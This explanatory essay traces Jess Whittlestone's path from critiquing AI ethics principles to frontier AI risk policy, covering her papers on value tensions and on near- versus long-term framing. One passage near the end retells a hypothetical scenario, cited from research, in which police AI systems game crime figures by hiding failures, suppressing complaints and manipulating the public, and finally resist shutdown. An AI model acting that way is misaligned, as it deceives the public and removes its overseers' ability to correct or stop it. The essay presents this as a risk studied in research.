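# Jess Whittlestone's path from critiquing AI ethics principles to frontier AI risk policy

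## Who Jess Whittlestone is and where she has worked

Jess Whittlestone is a British researcher who works on AI policy, the laws and government decisions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. In 2019, at the University of Cambridge, she co-wrote an early critique of AI ethics principles. These are short lists of values, such as fairness, privacy and autonomy, that companies, governments and professional bodies say AI should respect. In March 2022 she became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a UK think tank that advises government on very large-scale dangers. She is now a senior adviser there.

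Whittlestone's early career makes it harder to believe that she switched sides from AI ethics to AI safety, as the paper and the job together suggest. Researchers in the two fields have often been at odds. Her first job after university was at a careers charity in the effective altruism movement, which encourages people to use evidence and reason to do the most good they can. While there, more than four years before she took a research post in AI, she wrote sympathetically about giving weight to the far future.

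### AI ethics and AI safety

The AI ethics community studies and campaigns against the harms that AI systems do to people, such as a hiring program marking down women or a company gathering personal data without consent. AI safety research aims to prevent accidents and catastrophes, especially from very capable systems that might help someone make a biological weapon or escape human control.

Much safety work is about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Crary (2026) recounts in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy* that the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2002. "Extreme risk" is broader and covers any risk of very large-scale harm, including existential risk. The risk of a pandemic that killed millions but left civilisation standing would count.

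AI ethics and AI safety researchers disagree partly about evidence. Ethics researchers can point to people whom existing systems have harmed, and many doubt that a catastrophe from future AI is likely or near. Safety researchers answer that some harms would be too large to learn from afterwards, so governments have to act before the evidence is complete. Attention is also limited, and each side can see the other's cause as a distraction.

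That complaint became very public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most advanced systems for at least six months. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers who also worked on AI's risks to society. These researchers objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and neglected harms the industry was already causing.

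Some of the suspicion is directed at effective altruism itself. Part of the movement turned to longtermism, which Fortune (2025) sums up as the idea that preventing existential risks should come before short-term causes. AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning organisation that studies automated decision-making, takes long-term risks seriously, but in September 2025 it argued that longtermism and effective altruism have weaknesses when applied to AI's social and political effects. It also argued that they attract outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

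It is harder to say how deep the hostility runs. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) quotes a November 2022 talk in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that the two communities "despise each other". Aaronson had just begun a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI, and a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. He also made the remark as part of a Monty Python joke. It is better evidence of the communities' reputation for hostility than of how most researchers treat one another.

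Both the talk and the pause letter also came after Whittlestone had moved to CLTR, so they are weak evidence of the atmosphere in which she chose her jobs. But the division already existed by 2020, when she co-wrote a paper against sorting AI research into near-term and long-term work. TIME's 2023 profile of her placed her in neither camp.

### Oxford, 80,000 Hours and Warwick

Whittlestone graduated from Oxford in mathematics and philosophy in June 2012. In a short 80,000 Hours profile, *Jess Whittlestone*, she wrote that she had thought about research in philosophy of mind or cognitive science but doubted it would help many people. That July she came across 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers, and in October she began an internship there. She credited the charity with her pledge to give away a tenth of her lifetime earnings.

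She stayed for about a year, full time. According to a biography on the effective altruism movement's website, she played a key role in developing the charity's coaching process and its research. Her 80,000 Hours archive holds 34 blog posts from August 2012 to October 2013, most of them about choosing a job, on topics such as when to trust a gut feeling, how biases distort career decisions, and whether employers should stop interviewing people. Two are interviews with Bostrom and with Anders Sandberg, his colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The interviews connect her to that circle, but their titles, which are about how to choose a research topic and how to make a difference in research, don't show what she thought about AI.

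In 80,000 Hours' *Why I'm doing a PhD* (2013), Whittlestone explained why she was leaving. She had weighed a doctorate against staying on and discussed the choice with more than twenty people. She judged that staying would probably do more good at once, but that a doctorate was better for what the charity calls career capital, the skills, contacts and credentials that let a person do more later.

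She prioritised keeping her options open because she was unsure which causes mattered most. She thought nobody knew enough to say which problems would be best to work on in ten or twenty years, and she was "very wary" of fixing on one early. She leaned towards work that would be useful whichever cause proved most important, such as improving people's rationality or ability to cooperate. Her list of possible careers included academia, a start-up, a foundation and 80,000 Hours itself, and the post does not mention AI.

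Whittlestone wrote that she cared about people and animals being better off, whether or not they were alive at the same time as her. She was "sympathetic" to the philosopher Nick Beckstead's argument that we should be concerned with how our actions affect the far future, not just the near term. She added that whether to worry about human extinction depends partly on how much one values people who will live thousands of years from now.

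She published this at the time, so it is good evidence that her interest in the distant future came before her work on AI ethics. It does not make her a settled longtermist, since she said she was sceptical that spelling out her moral views in more detail would be useful. She also worried in a footnote that 80,000 Hours and related organisations might lack experience and diversity. She feared blind spots in her own thinking if she mixed too little with other people, especially older and more experienced ones.

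Whittlestone did her doctorate in behavioural science at Warwick Business School. She worked on confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour evidence for what one already believes. According to an early University of Cambridge biography, she suggested that this bias, which psychologists usually treat as a flaw, is not necessarily as irrational as it seems. She also wrote as a freelance journalist for Quartz, Vox and Aeon.

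### From Whitehall to Cambridge

During her PhD she worked part-time for a year at the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that began inside the UK Cabinet Office and applies findings from behavioural science to public policy. In CSER's *Meet the Researcher* interview (April 2021), she says her involvement with AI began there. Several of her projects involved advising government departments on data science and machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data. She was struck by how keen officials were to use these tools "despite not really understanding what they could(n't) do".

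Meanwhile, progress in AI was becoming visible, most notably at DeepMind in London, and people in policy circles were starting to ask how the technology might affect society and how to limit the harm. Whittlestone was by then "pretty convinced" that the effects would be enormous, and it seemed an important time to join the discussion. When a postdoctoral position in AI policy came up in early 2018 at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), she applied and got it.

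She gave this account three years later, for her employer's website, and it goes straight from her degree to her doctorate without mentioning 80,000 Hours. It is still plausible, because her first project at CFI fits it closely. In 2018 slides on the website of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications technology, Whittlestone described a plan to narrow the gap between policymakers and technical experts. She and her partners would talk to people on both sides, study how governments had handled biotechnology and climate change, and develop concrete proposals within a year, starting with the UK. Her Cambridge biography from this period also mentions an interest in how to avoid harmful misperceptions of AI's capabilities and risks.

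The critique of AI ethics principles came out of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which studies what AI may do to society and works on both ethics and safety. One CFI project draws together research on the ethics of algorithms, data and AI. Another covers safety and security problems, some of them immediate and some that may appear only with more powerful systems. In its profile of Whittlestone, CFI connects the two subjects, saying that she works on AI ethics and policy, with a particular focus on what people can do today to make AI safe and beneficial in the long term.

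She later worked at both CFI and its sister institution, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre that studies dangers that could end or cripple human civilisation. In April 2021 she was a senior research associate there. By the time she left Cambridge, she was a senior research fellow and deputy director of AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme that spans the two centres.

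In the 2021 interview, she described decision-making as the link between her jobs. As a doctoral student she had thought about individuals' biases and how to improve on them. She had since come to think that the decisions of societies and institutions mattered even more, and that making the right decisions about AI would be hugely important. She had also hoped that AI might help people make better decisions by making up for some of their weaknesses.

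Whittlestone said she worked on existential risk because she wanted to use her time and her privileged position to make the world better for the future. She also liked big, abstract questions, and this field let her pursue them while doing concrete things and dealing with people outside universities. She said there were many other ways to make the world better.

Whittlestone worried most that societies were producing powerful technologies faster than they could adapt the institutions that have to manage them. Her remedies included reducing inequality, holding powerful actors to account, giving more people a voice and promoting international cooperation, all of which many AI ethics researchers could have endorsed. She thought it was worth preparing for scenarios in which people lose control to AI of human level or above, but that these scenarios gave too narrow a picture of how AI might contribute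 to existential risk.

### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience

Whittlestone knew CLTR's founders before they hired her. In June 2021 she published the report *Future Proof* with ten others, including Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, who ran the think tank, and Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer et al., 2021) argued that Covid-19 gave the UK government a rare chance to prepare for the next extreme event, whatever it turned out to be, and listed steps for ministers to take within twelve months.

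CLTR was founded in 2020 and has its offices in Whitehall, among the ministries it advises. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, divides CLTR's work into extreme AI risks, extreme biological risks and the government's general capacity to manage risk. CLTR defines extreme risks on its *About* page as "high impact threats with global reach". Its examples include natural or AI-engineered pandemics, a gradual handover of important decisions to AI, AI-driven threats to democracy, and major accidents where AI runs critical infrastructure. Nuclear weapons and extreme climate change also meet the definition, but CLTR does not currently focus on them.

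On the same page, CLTR acknowledges a limited debt to effective altruism, mainly for the habit of looking for problems that are important, neglected and tractable. It also lists as influences academic research on existential risk, risk management in private companies, and social justice, by which it means concern for the victims of events such as Covid-19. The job was partly a return to effective altruism for Whittlestone, who had started in that movement.

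Whittlestone and Gabriella Overödder, an operations manager, were the first two people CLTR hired besides its two founders. Whittlestone's job was to develop CLTR's main recommendations on AI and argue for them with senior officials. She had already advised the government's Office for AI and its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation while at Cambridge. In the hiring announcement, she said she was joining when there was "a real opportunity to shape policy related to extreme risks", particularly on responsible AI development.

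The statement is limited evidence, because people rarely say anything awkward in a hiring announcement. In it she gave reasons to do with influence and colleagues, and did not describe any change in her view of AI or its dangers.

She no longer heads CLTR's AI team. By November 2025 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation of which she is an affiliate, had changed her listed title to senior adviser. In 2026 GovAI's *Team* page still listed her as a senior adviser on AI policy at CLTR, and Hamish Hobbs as the think tank's director of AI policy. Hobbs appears to have taken over leading that work, although his title differs from her old one. Several outdated biographies still call her head of AI policy, including OECD's *Jess Whittlestone* and GovAI's separate profile of her, also titled *Jess Whittlestone*. She still held that post when TIME profiled her in 2023,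 so she changed roles between then and November 2025.

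## The 2019 critique of AI ethics principles

Organizations published many sets of AI ethics principles in 2017 and 2018. The Future of Life Institute's Asilomar AI Principles, which accompanied a 2017 conference, cover research practice, the values AI should respect and long-term issues. Several thousand researchers and others signed them. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, issued general principles for autonomous systems in December 2017. In 2018, a House of Lords committee suggested five principles for a code that other countries could adopt, and Google published its own list.

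Nearly all the lists of AI ethics principles included fairness, privacy, and the ideas that AI should serve the common good and not harm people or undermine their rights. In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) asked how much this agreement meant, since they could not tell whether many groups had independently reached a deep consensus or had simply read the same papers.

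Whittlestone's co-authors were Rune Nyrup, Anna Alexandrova and Stephen Cave, all at CFI in Cambridge. In 2019 the four also wrote a longer research roadmap with Kanta Dihal, *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence*, for the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds social research. In the roadmap's footnotes, they disclosed that some of them had helped to develop the Asilomar principles and that some had given evidence to the Lords committee, so the criticism came partly from people who had been involved in writing principles.

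Whittlestone and her co-authors still thought principles were useful. A short list condenses a complicated subject into a few points that people from different fields can understand and agree on. It can give the values it names more weight inside an institution, reassure the public, and provide a starting point for professional codes, standards and law. But they objected that a list gives little help to someone who has to make a decision.

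### Three limits from bioethics

Bioethicists, who study ethical questions in medicine and biology, have worked with principles for decades. The four most prominent are beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. Even Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, leading advocates of this approach, accept that the four are not enough without an account of how each applies in a particular situation and how to balance them when they conflict. Whittlestone and colleagues took three problems from the bioethics debate and applied them to AI.

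Principles are often too general to guide action, and they tend to lose support as they become more specific. Most people can agree that AI should be for "the benefit of humanity" because the phrase commits them to almost nothing, and people with opposed politics can all claim to follow it. A pledge not to develop autonomous weapons is much more useful, since anyone can check whether a company has kept it, but it applies to only one sector and many people reject it.

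Principles also conflict. A hospital that wants to do as much good as possible with patient data may have to accept a greater risk to privacy, and a list that includes both values does not show which should take priority.

People also interpret the same principle differently. Almost everyone favours fairness, but there are deep political disagreements about what it is, so an instruction to make an algorithm "fair" doesn't settle which standard it should meet. In the roadmap, Whittlestone and colleagues imagined an algorithm that makes healthcare decisions. An egalitarian would check whether it produces equal outcomes for all groups of patients. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off would choose whatever helps them most, even if the gap between groups grew or the average result got worse. A third person might want to know which patients were ill through their own choices, and would then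 have to decide whether smoking or obesity is a free choice.

### Tensions between values

Whittlestone and her co-authors wanted the field to focus on tensions. They defined a tension as any conflict between two things people value, such as privacy and better healthcare, where it "appears necessary to give up one in order to realise the other". The word "appears" matters because some of these conflicts go away on closer study.

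In a strict trade-off, nobody can get more of one value without losing some of another. Other tensions are practical, and exist only because of the current state of technology or society. For example, machine learning often needs a lot of personal data, but better methods might give the same benefits with much less risk to privacy. More research can help with a practical tension, while a strict trade-off requires a choice between the values.

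The roadmap's third category is the false dilemma, in which an acceptable alternative already exists. For example, a company might insist that customers must give up privacy to use its product, without having properly looked for another way to build it.

Whittlestone and colleagues thought it was useful to focus on tensions, which are more specific than abstract values but more general than the details of a single case. In Google DeepMind's project with London's Royal Free Hospital, for example, diagnosing kidney injury early conflicted with keeping patient records private. Other projects would probably face the same conflict, and people could compare several of them to learn what works and then write standards that fit different situations.

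They named four tensions that they expected to be central, and in the roadmap they gave a hypothetical case for each.

| What AI offers | What it may cost | Hypothetical case |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate decisions and predictions | Fair and equal treatment | A court uses an algorithm to estimate who will reoffend. It is accurate on average, but among people who do not reoffend it rates black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. |
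| Personalised services and information | Solidarity and citizenship | An insurer predicts each customer's future needs so well that people with low needs stop supporting public services. |
| Better, more efficient services that use personal data | Privacy and autonomy | A hospital short of money gives a company patient data in return for a diagnostic tool, and cannot predict how others will use the data later. |
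| Convenience through automation | Self-actualisation and dignity | An assistant translates, answers scientific questions and makes art on request, and its users stop practising those skills. |

These are typical AI ethics concerns, and none of them involves a catastrophe.

The roadmap was mainly a plan for research. Whittlestone and her co-authors reviewed more than 100 academic papers and held three workshops, each with at least twenty experts. They recommended that researchers clarify ambiguous terms, study tensions and how to resolve them, and collect better evidence about what the technology can do, how people use it and what different groups want. In most of the computer science conferences and journals they checked for 2017, less than 1% of papers dealt directly with the technology's ethical or social effects.

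### An accurate diagnosis that nobody can explain

The paper's main example responds to the Lords committee, which had called it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Whittlestone and colleagues replied that some algorithms can diagnose medical conditions more accurately than doctors, and so might save lives, although people may not be able to explain their decisions in full. The study they cited is about prognosis, predicting how patients with disorders of consciousness will fare. Read literally, the Lords' rule would prevent a hospital from using either kind of system if it couldn't fully explain its decisions.

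To apply the tensions method, the hospital would first name the values on each side. Accuracy serves beneficence, because correct diagnoses save lives. The Lords' rule serves what some ethicists call explicability, which means that people can understand a system and that someone is accountable for it.

It would then have to work out what the rule requires. An algorithm can be opaque because its owner keeps it secret, because it is too complex for any human to follow, or because only specialists can follow it. Each problem has a different remedy. A patient may also want a different explanation than a doctor would. If a "satisfactory" explanation only has to include the main reasons for a diagnosis and the system's error rate, there may be little conflict.

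If a conflict remains, the next question is whether it is strict or practical. In the roadmap, Whittlestone and colleagues treated the conflict between accuracy and transparency as practical. The most accurate models tended to be complex and hard to understand, but researchers had begun to develop methods that made models more transparent without reducing their accuracy. It was still unclear how much those methods could achieve.

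The hospital can therefore use the system now and accept the loss of explanation, or wait while researchers look for something better. If it waits, some patients will get a worse diagnosis in the meantime. It could also combine the two, using the system where explanation matters least and supporting research for the other cases.

Deciding where the loss matters least requires evidence. The roadmap describes a scenario in which the UK health department is writing guidelines on this question. Officials would need to know which models are available for a task such as reading scans, how interpretable each is, and how much accuracy they would lose by choosing a simpler model. They would also need to know how dangerous a wrong diagnosis would be, whether there is another way to test the system's reliability, and how often doctors have to explain such decisions to patients.

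The last step is to make the trade-off. Cost-benefit analysis, which converts every gain and loss to a single scale such as money, can inform that judgement. But Whittlestone and her co-authors did not want the decision to rest on it, because the numbers can obscure controversial value judgements. They preferred public deliberation, in which small groups of citizens work through a controversy with help from experts and moderators. The result might be imperfect, but the people responsible should be able to defend it publicly.

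The method does not specify how many extra correct diagnoses would justify the loss of an explanation, or what to do if the citizens still disagree after deliberating. The four came closest to a verdict when they wrote that, in some situations, the benefit might be so high and the accuracy so reliable that all users would agree to use the algorithm. The decision is harder when some patients refuse, or when the system gets a diagnosis wrong and the patient wants to know why. The example is a good argument against a blanket ban on unexplainable systems, but a hospital would still have to decide for itself when to use one.

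### Regulation and long-term risk in the 2019 work

In their 2019 paper, Whittlestone and colleagues concluded that principles had to become standards, codes and "ultimately regulation" to be useful. They did not propose a particular law, and the roadmap is mostly about research priorities rather than policy. In the Nuffield Foundation's *AI ethics must move beyond lists of ‘principles’*, which announced the roadmap, Cave said more forcefully that principles risked distracting people from "measures with real bite, like regulation". The remark was Cave's own, but Whittlestone had co-written the paper's milder conclusion, so her later case for binding rules did not break with her work in AI ethics.

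To find more tensions, the four also suggested asking where uses of AI that help in the near term might bring long-term risks. Their example was personalisation, which may make life more convenient at first but gradually weaken autonomy, equality and solidarity, a very different risk from human extinction.

The roadmap comes closer to AI safety. One of its examples is a trade-off between getting the benefits of AI quickly and "taking extreme caution with the safety and robustness of advanced systems". Whittlestone and colleagues limited the project to short- and medium-term issues, but noted that others, especially Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, were working on the longer-term challenges of advanced AI. They thought it would be valuable to study how the two sets of priorities related.

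One example and one footnote in a long report by five people are only slight evidence of Whittlestone's own views, but they show that she and her co-authors had long-term AI risk in mind in 2019 and saw it as connected to their subject.

### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute, published a harsher critique, *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, in November 2019. He counted at least 84 initiatives that had produced AI principles or similar statements. He agreed that the principles were vague and hid real disagreements, and he cited the Nuffield roadmap for its comparison with medical ethics. But he thought the bigger problem was that AI lacked what had made principles work in medicine. He warned in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Principles are no guarantee of ethical AI, says Oxford ethicist* (2019) that "a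 simple copy and paste" from medicine would therefore not be enough.

Doctors and patients broadly share the aim of promoting the patient's health, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. Private AI developers, by contrast, owe their main duties to shareholders. Mittelstadt argued that this makes ethical decision-making competitive rather than cooperative.

Medicine also has a long professional history, in which failures led to reform. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 was a response to Nazi experiments on people, and the Belmont Report of 1978 was a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many professions with different cultures, and may never see how their decisions affect people.

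Medicine has built up ethics committees, professional boards and precedents that turn principles into everyday practice. AI developers had no proven equivalent. They also faced no penalty comparable to a doctor losing the licence to practise, since most software engineers do not need a licence. Mittelstadt cited a meta-analysis of earlier studies, which found that simply having a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes helped only when organisations made them part of their culture and enforced them.

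One weakness of the tensions method is that it depends on people balancing values in good faith. The diagnostic example is a favourable test because doctors already have duties to patients and can be held to account. A company that sells predictions to courts has no patient whose interests it must put first. It may also profit from presenting a practical conflict as unavoidable, since that excuses it from looking for a better solution. Whittlestone and her co-authors recognised such false dilemmas, but their method gives nobody the power to make a company look for alternatives.

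Whittlestone and colleagues gave a partial answer in the roadmap, where they wrote that tensions would be resolved in practice only with suitable institutions, laws and governance structures. Mittelstadt explained why AI lacked them. But stronger institutions would not make the tensions method unnecessary. Even if a law required a company to act in patients' interests, someone would still have to decide whether an accurate diagnosis or an explainable one served patients better.

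Mittelstadt recommended case studies of AI systems inside companies, more scrutiny of businesses as well as individual developers, and licences for developers of high-risk systems such as facial recognition for the police. These would be something like a doctor's licence to practise, rather than government permission to release a particular model. He also thought stronger accountability was unlikely in the near term, which was a fair prediction for the UK. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that AI systems are still opaque, the law on them is "patchy and confused", and powerful developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems.

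A month later, Mittelstadt wrote about AI companies' warnings of existential risk with Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at the same institute. In *AI's existential crisis*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argued that ordinary people pay for this technology and keep it going, so they should insist on more than assurances about growth when its makers warn that it could be an existential danger. This argument, which does not imply that the risks are imaginary, is close to his complaint in 2019 that companies could gain trust by signing up to vague ethical commitments that required nothing of them.

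Mittelstadt emphasized what the public should demand of the companies, while Whittlestone had gone to work on the extreme risks themselves. Both had argued in 2019 that principles were not enough and that regulation was needed, so that view alone cannot explain her move to CLTR.

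## The 2020 argument against dividing AI research into near-term and long-term

By 2020, researchers often sorted work on AI's effects into two kinds. Near-term work dealt with problems that people already faced or soon would, such as biased algorithms and the loss of privacy. Long-term work mostly concerned much more advanced systems, especially ones that might match or exceed human intelligence. Whittlestone's 2019 critique of principles was mainly near-term work, although she and her co-authors had also thought about long-term issues.

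Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". The presentists he quoted included Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher, who complained that "hand-wringing" about superintelligent machines drew attention away from the discrimination that algorithms were already causing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that it was a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. Stephen Cave was also one of Whittlestone's co-authors that year.

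Whittlestone and Carina Prunkl, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked what the labels "near-term" and "long-term" meant. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020), they concluded that people used the labels inconsistently and relied on them too much.

### Four dimensions behind two labels

One of their examples was Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to AI policy careers for 80,000 Hours. Brundage defined near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced. These definitions aren't opposites, because the first depends on when society faces an issue and the second on how advanced AI is.

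Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mixed up four dimensions: how advanced the AI is (capabilities), how far into the future its effects reach (impacts), how well people understand an issue (certainty), and how large the effects would be (extremity). All four are matters of degree, so a researcher could study AI that is somewhat better than today's, or effects that appear in ten years.

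"Near-term" might refer to either capabilities or impacts. Certainty and extremity have less to do with time, and the paper treats them mainly as reasons for choosing a topic. They often conflict, because someone who wants to work on the largest possible effects usually has to accept more speculation. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that this conflict was a central cause of the split. But they thought some problems with fairly high stakes were close enough to existing technology for researchers to make progress on them. The 2019 paper had made a similar point about conflicts between values.

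To show what the two labels hide, they drew a grid with capabilities along the bottom and impacts up the side. One issue for each corner might be:

| | Today's AI | Much more advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Effects far into the future** | Unfair algorithms cause inequality that lasts for generations | AI threatens humanity's survival |
| **Immediate effects** | An algorithm discriminates against people applying for jobs | A new system suddenly puts most office workers out of work |

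The office workers are only an illustration, while the other three corners follow the paper's discussion. The top left corner is the most important for the paper's argument, because researchers who classify biased algorithms as "near-term" may never ask whether the resulting inequality could become irreversible. Prunkl and Whittlestone asked the same about privacy, since AI that needs a lot of personal data may be changing what people expect to keep private.

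They also placed some research groups on the grid. The AI Now Institute at New York University, which studies the social effects of existing systems, was in the bottom left. GovAI, then part of Oxford, was mostly along the top, which covers the distant effects of both current and advanced AI. CFI, where Whittlestone worked, covered a much wider area.

### How Etzioni and Bostrom talked past each other

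In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that AI much more intelligent than humans could threaten humanity's existence. Two years later, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni replied in MIT Technology Review, using survey data to argue that experts did not expect such systems soon. According to Baum, Etzioni suggested that AI more than 25 years away did not deserve attention.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, answered that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence being imminent. A danger more than 25 years away can still be worth preparing for, particularly if preparing takes a long time.

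In terms of the four dimensions, Etzioni addressed when advanced capabilities would arrive, while Bostrom was mainly concerned with how extreme the result could be. Etzioni could have been right about the date without refuting Bostrom. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two men actually disagreed about how important it was to work on the problem now and whether anyone could make progress on it. They thought the idea of two opposed camps encourages this sort of mistake, because people assume they already know what the other side believes.

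This is a good diagnosis, but it understates how much timing matters. If superintelligence is 50 years away, researchers know less about what it will look like, and later researchers will have time to work on it. The paper lists the speed of AI progress among the reasons people disagree, so Etzioni's survey data were relevant to the dispute even though they could not settle it.

### What the two sides disagree about

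Some of the disagreements are about what people ought to value. Researchers may differ over whether we owe more to people alive today than to future generations, or whether to help the worst-off first. Prunkl and Whittlestone expected someone who gives priority to the worst-off to work on AI and social justice, whatever that person thought about speculative risks.

People can share a value and still choose different problems. Baum pointed out that a belief in equality can support either near-term or long-term priorities. It is a reason to oppose racial bias in criminal sentencing, but if all lives count equally, including future ones, it is also a reason to prioritise whatever will affect the most people over the long run.

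Other disagreements are empirical. Researchers differ on how fast AI will improve, how much damage a loss of privacy would do over time, how likely advanced AI is to threaten human existence, and whether work done today could help. The computer scientist Andrew Ng said he didn't worry about advanced AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. This is mainly a claim that nobody can do useful work on the problem yet.

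Prunkl and Whittlestone made three recommendations. Researchers should say what they mean by "near-term" and "long-term", including whether they mean capabilities or impacts. They should state the assumptions behind their priorities. They should also try to understand why other people's priorities differ, and conferences and journals could help by making room for that debate. Among their good examples, Prunkl and Whittlestone included Dafoe's research agenda for GovAI because he openly stated that it focused on extreme risks, although they thought he could have explained why.

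At least one organisation on the ethics side welcomed the paper. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) called it "much needed" and said it provided concrete language for discussing other people's work. The summary also contains a small misunderstanding of the kind the paper warned about. It replaced "race dynamics", which Prunkl and Whittlestone had listed among long-term issues, with "race relations". In this field, "race dynamics" usually means competition to develop AI first.

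### From the grid to extreme risks

Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their own research in the top left of the grid, which covers the medium-to-long-term impacts of near-to-medium-term AI. They chose this area mainly because other researchers had neglected it. Effective altruists often choose problems this way, and Whittlestone had worked for a charity that recommended doing so, but many academics also look for gaps in the literature.

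The research plans she described in her April 2021 interview with CSER followed from that position. They had three strands. The first and most developed, with her colleague Sam Clarke, was to map how AI could contribute to extreme risks without reaching superintelligence. The second was about how techniques then attracting a lot of research, such as generative models, might turn into products over the next five to ten years. The third was to develop ways for many more people, not only experts, to help imagine which AI futures they wanted or wished to avoid.

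She saw the five-to-ten-year range as a "sweet spot" in which people might foresee a problem early enough to prepare for it. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* makes a similar case for looking 5 to 15 years ahead. It bases this on the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, but by the time they are clear it is often too late to change them.

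The first strand followed from her view that focusing on loss of control to human-level AI was "quite a narrow way of thinking" about existential risk. She thought less capable systems could also have extreme effects, and that nobody had a clear picture of which scenarios mattered most. Her position on capabilities had hardly changed since 2020, but by then, almost a year before she joined CLTR, she was putting more emphasis on how extreme the effects could be.

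Whittlestone's work with Clarke became *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, which came out in August 2022, after she had moved. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) defined long-term impacts as those that many future generations would feel, and suggested that the far future might begin in about 100 years. They looked for ways AI could make a global catastrophe or human extinction more or less likely, "lock in" some feature of the world for an extremely long time, or permanently change how good life is.

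They grouped what they found into five areas:

- In science, AI could speed up research enormously. This might end many diseases or make it easier to create dangerous pathogens, and they could not say which effect would be larger.
- In conflict, automated systems could give a false warning of attack or start firing by mistake. AI could also help countries cooperate, but they saw more investment going into uses that make conflict worse.
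- In power and inequality, they thought that much greater concentration was a real possibility on current trends.
- In what people know and believe, tools for persuasion could destroy trust in reliable sources, which would make the next pandemic harder to manage.
- In the values that shape the future, AI could give people more control over where society goes, or take that control away.

The last area includes the loss-of-control scenario that Whittlestone had found too narrow on its own. She and Clarke took it seriously and worked through an example based on a scenario by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In it, police forces use AI systems trained to reduce reported crime. At first reported crime falls and law enforcement seems to be improving, so the police train fewer people and come to depend on the systems. As the systems improve, they also learn to lower the figures by hiding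 failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating the public. Eventually they may resist being switched off, because reported crime would rise again if humans took over.

Clarke and Whittlestone added that predictive policing algorithms already had a smaller version of this problem, since they were designed to minimise reported crime rather than actual crime. This example illustrates why Whittlestone disliked the near-term and long-term labels, because the same flaw, a poor measure of what people want, could cause unfair police patrols today and a loss of human control later.

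### Can today's algorithms have effects that last for centuries?

One objection to the top left of the grid is that it is unclear how the harm an unfair algorithm does now would last for centuries, since a company can replace the algorithm and a government can ban it. If Prunkl and Whittlestone meant only that the harm might last several decades, people who care mainly about the far future have little reason to be interested. They raised the question of lasting inequality in the 2020 paper but did not describe a mechanism.

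Clarke and Whittlestone described how AI could concentrate power. Companies with more data, computing power and talent build better products, win more customers and can then afford still more of all three. People without those advantages get fewer of the benefits and more of the harm. A group that became powerful enough could use AI to find and suppress its opponents, or build its own aims into systems that keep pursuing them indefinitely.

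This only partly answers the objection. The first steps are already happening, but the later ones, which would make inequality last for centuries, mostly require more capable AI. Clarke and Whittlestone also acknowledged that there was little analysis of the long-term effects of these trends. At the same 2022 conference, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen went further in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, arguing that there are causal pathways from AI to existential risk that don't depend on hypothetical future capabilities. Even if they are right, those pathways could still be very unlikely.

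### Baum's alternatives and the competition for money

Baum had proposed a different solution two years before Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper. He wanted presentists and futurists to unite as "societalists", who think people should develop AI for the good of society, against "intellectualists", who pursue it for its own sake. Societalists could work together on changing the norms of AI research, on technical safety methods that apply to both current and future systems, and on policy. For example, officials who learned about AI to regulate current products would be better prepared for more advanced ones.

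Baum cited Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (May 2020) as one of several attempts to bridge the divide, and suggested the medium term as common ground. He warned that it might instead be a "dead zone", too uncertain for presentists and not important enough for futurists. He found mixed evidence that it could serve as common ground. The evidence was strongest for the institutions that govern AI, because they can last a long time. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, for instance, still reflect the outcome of the Second World War.

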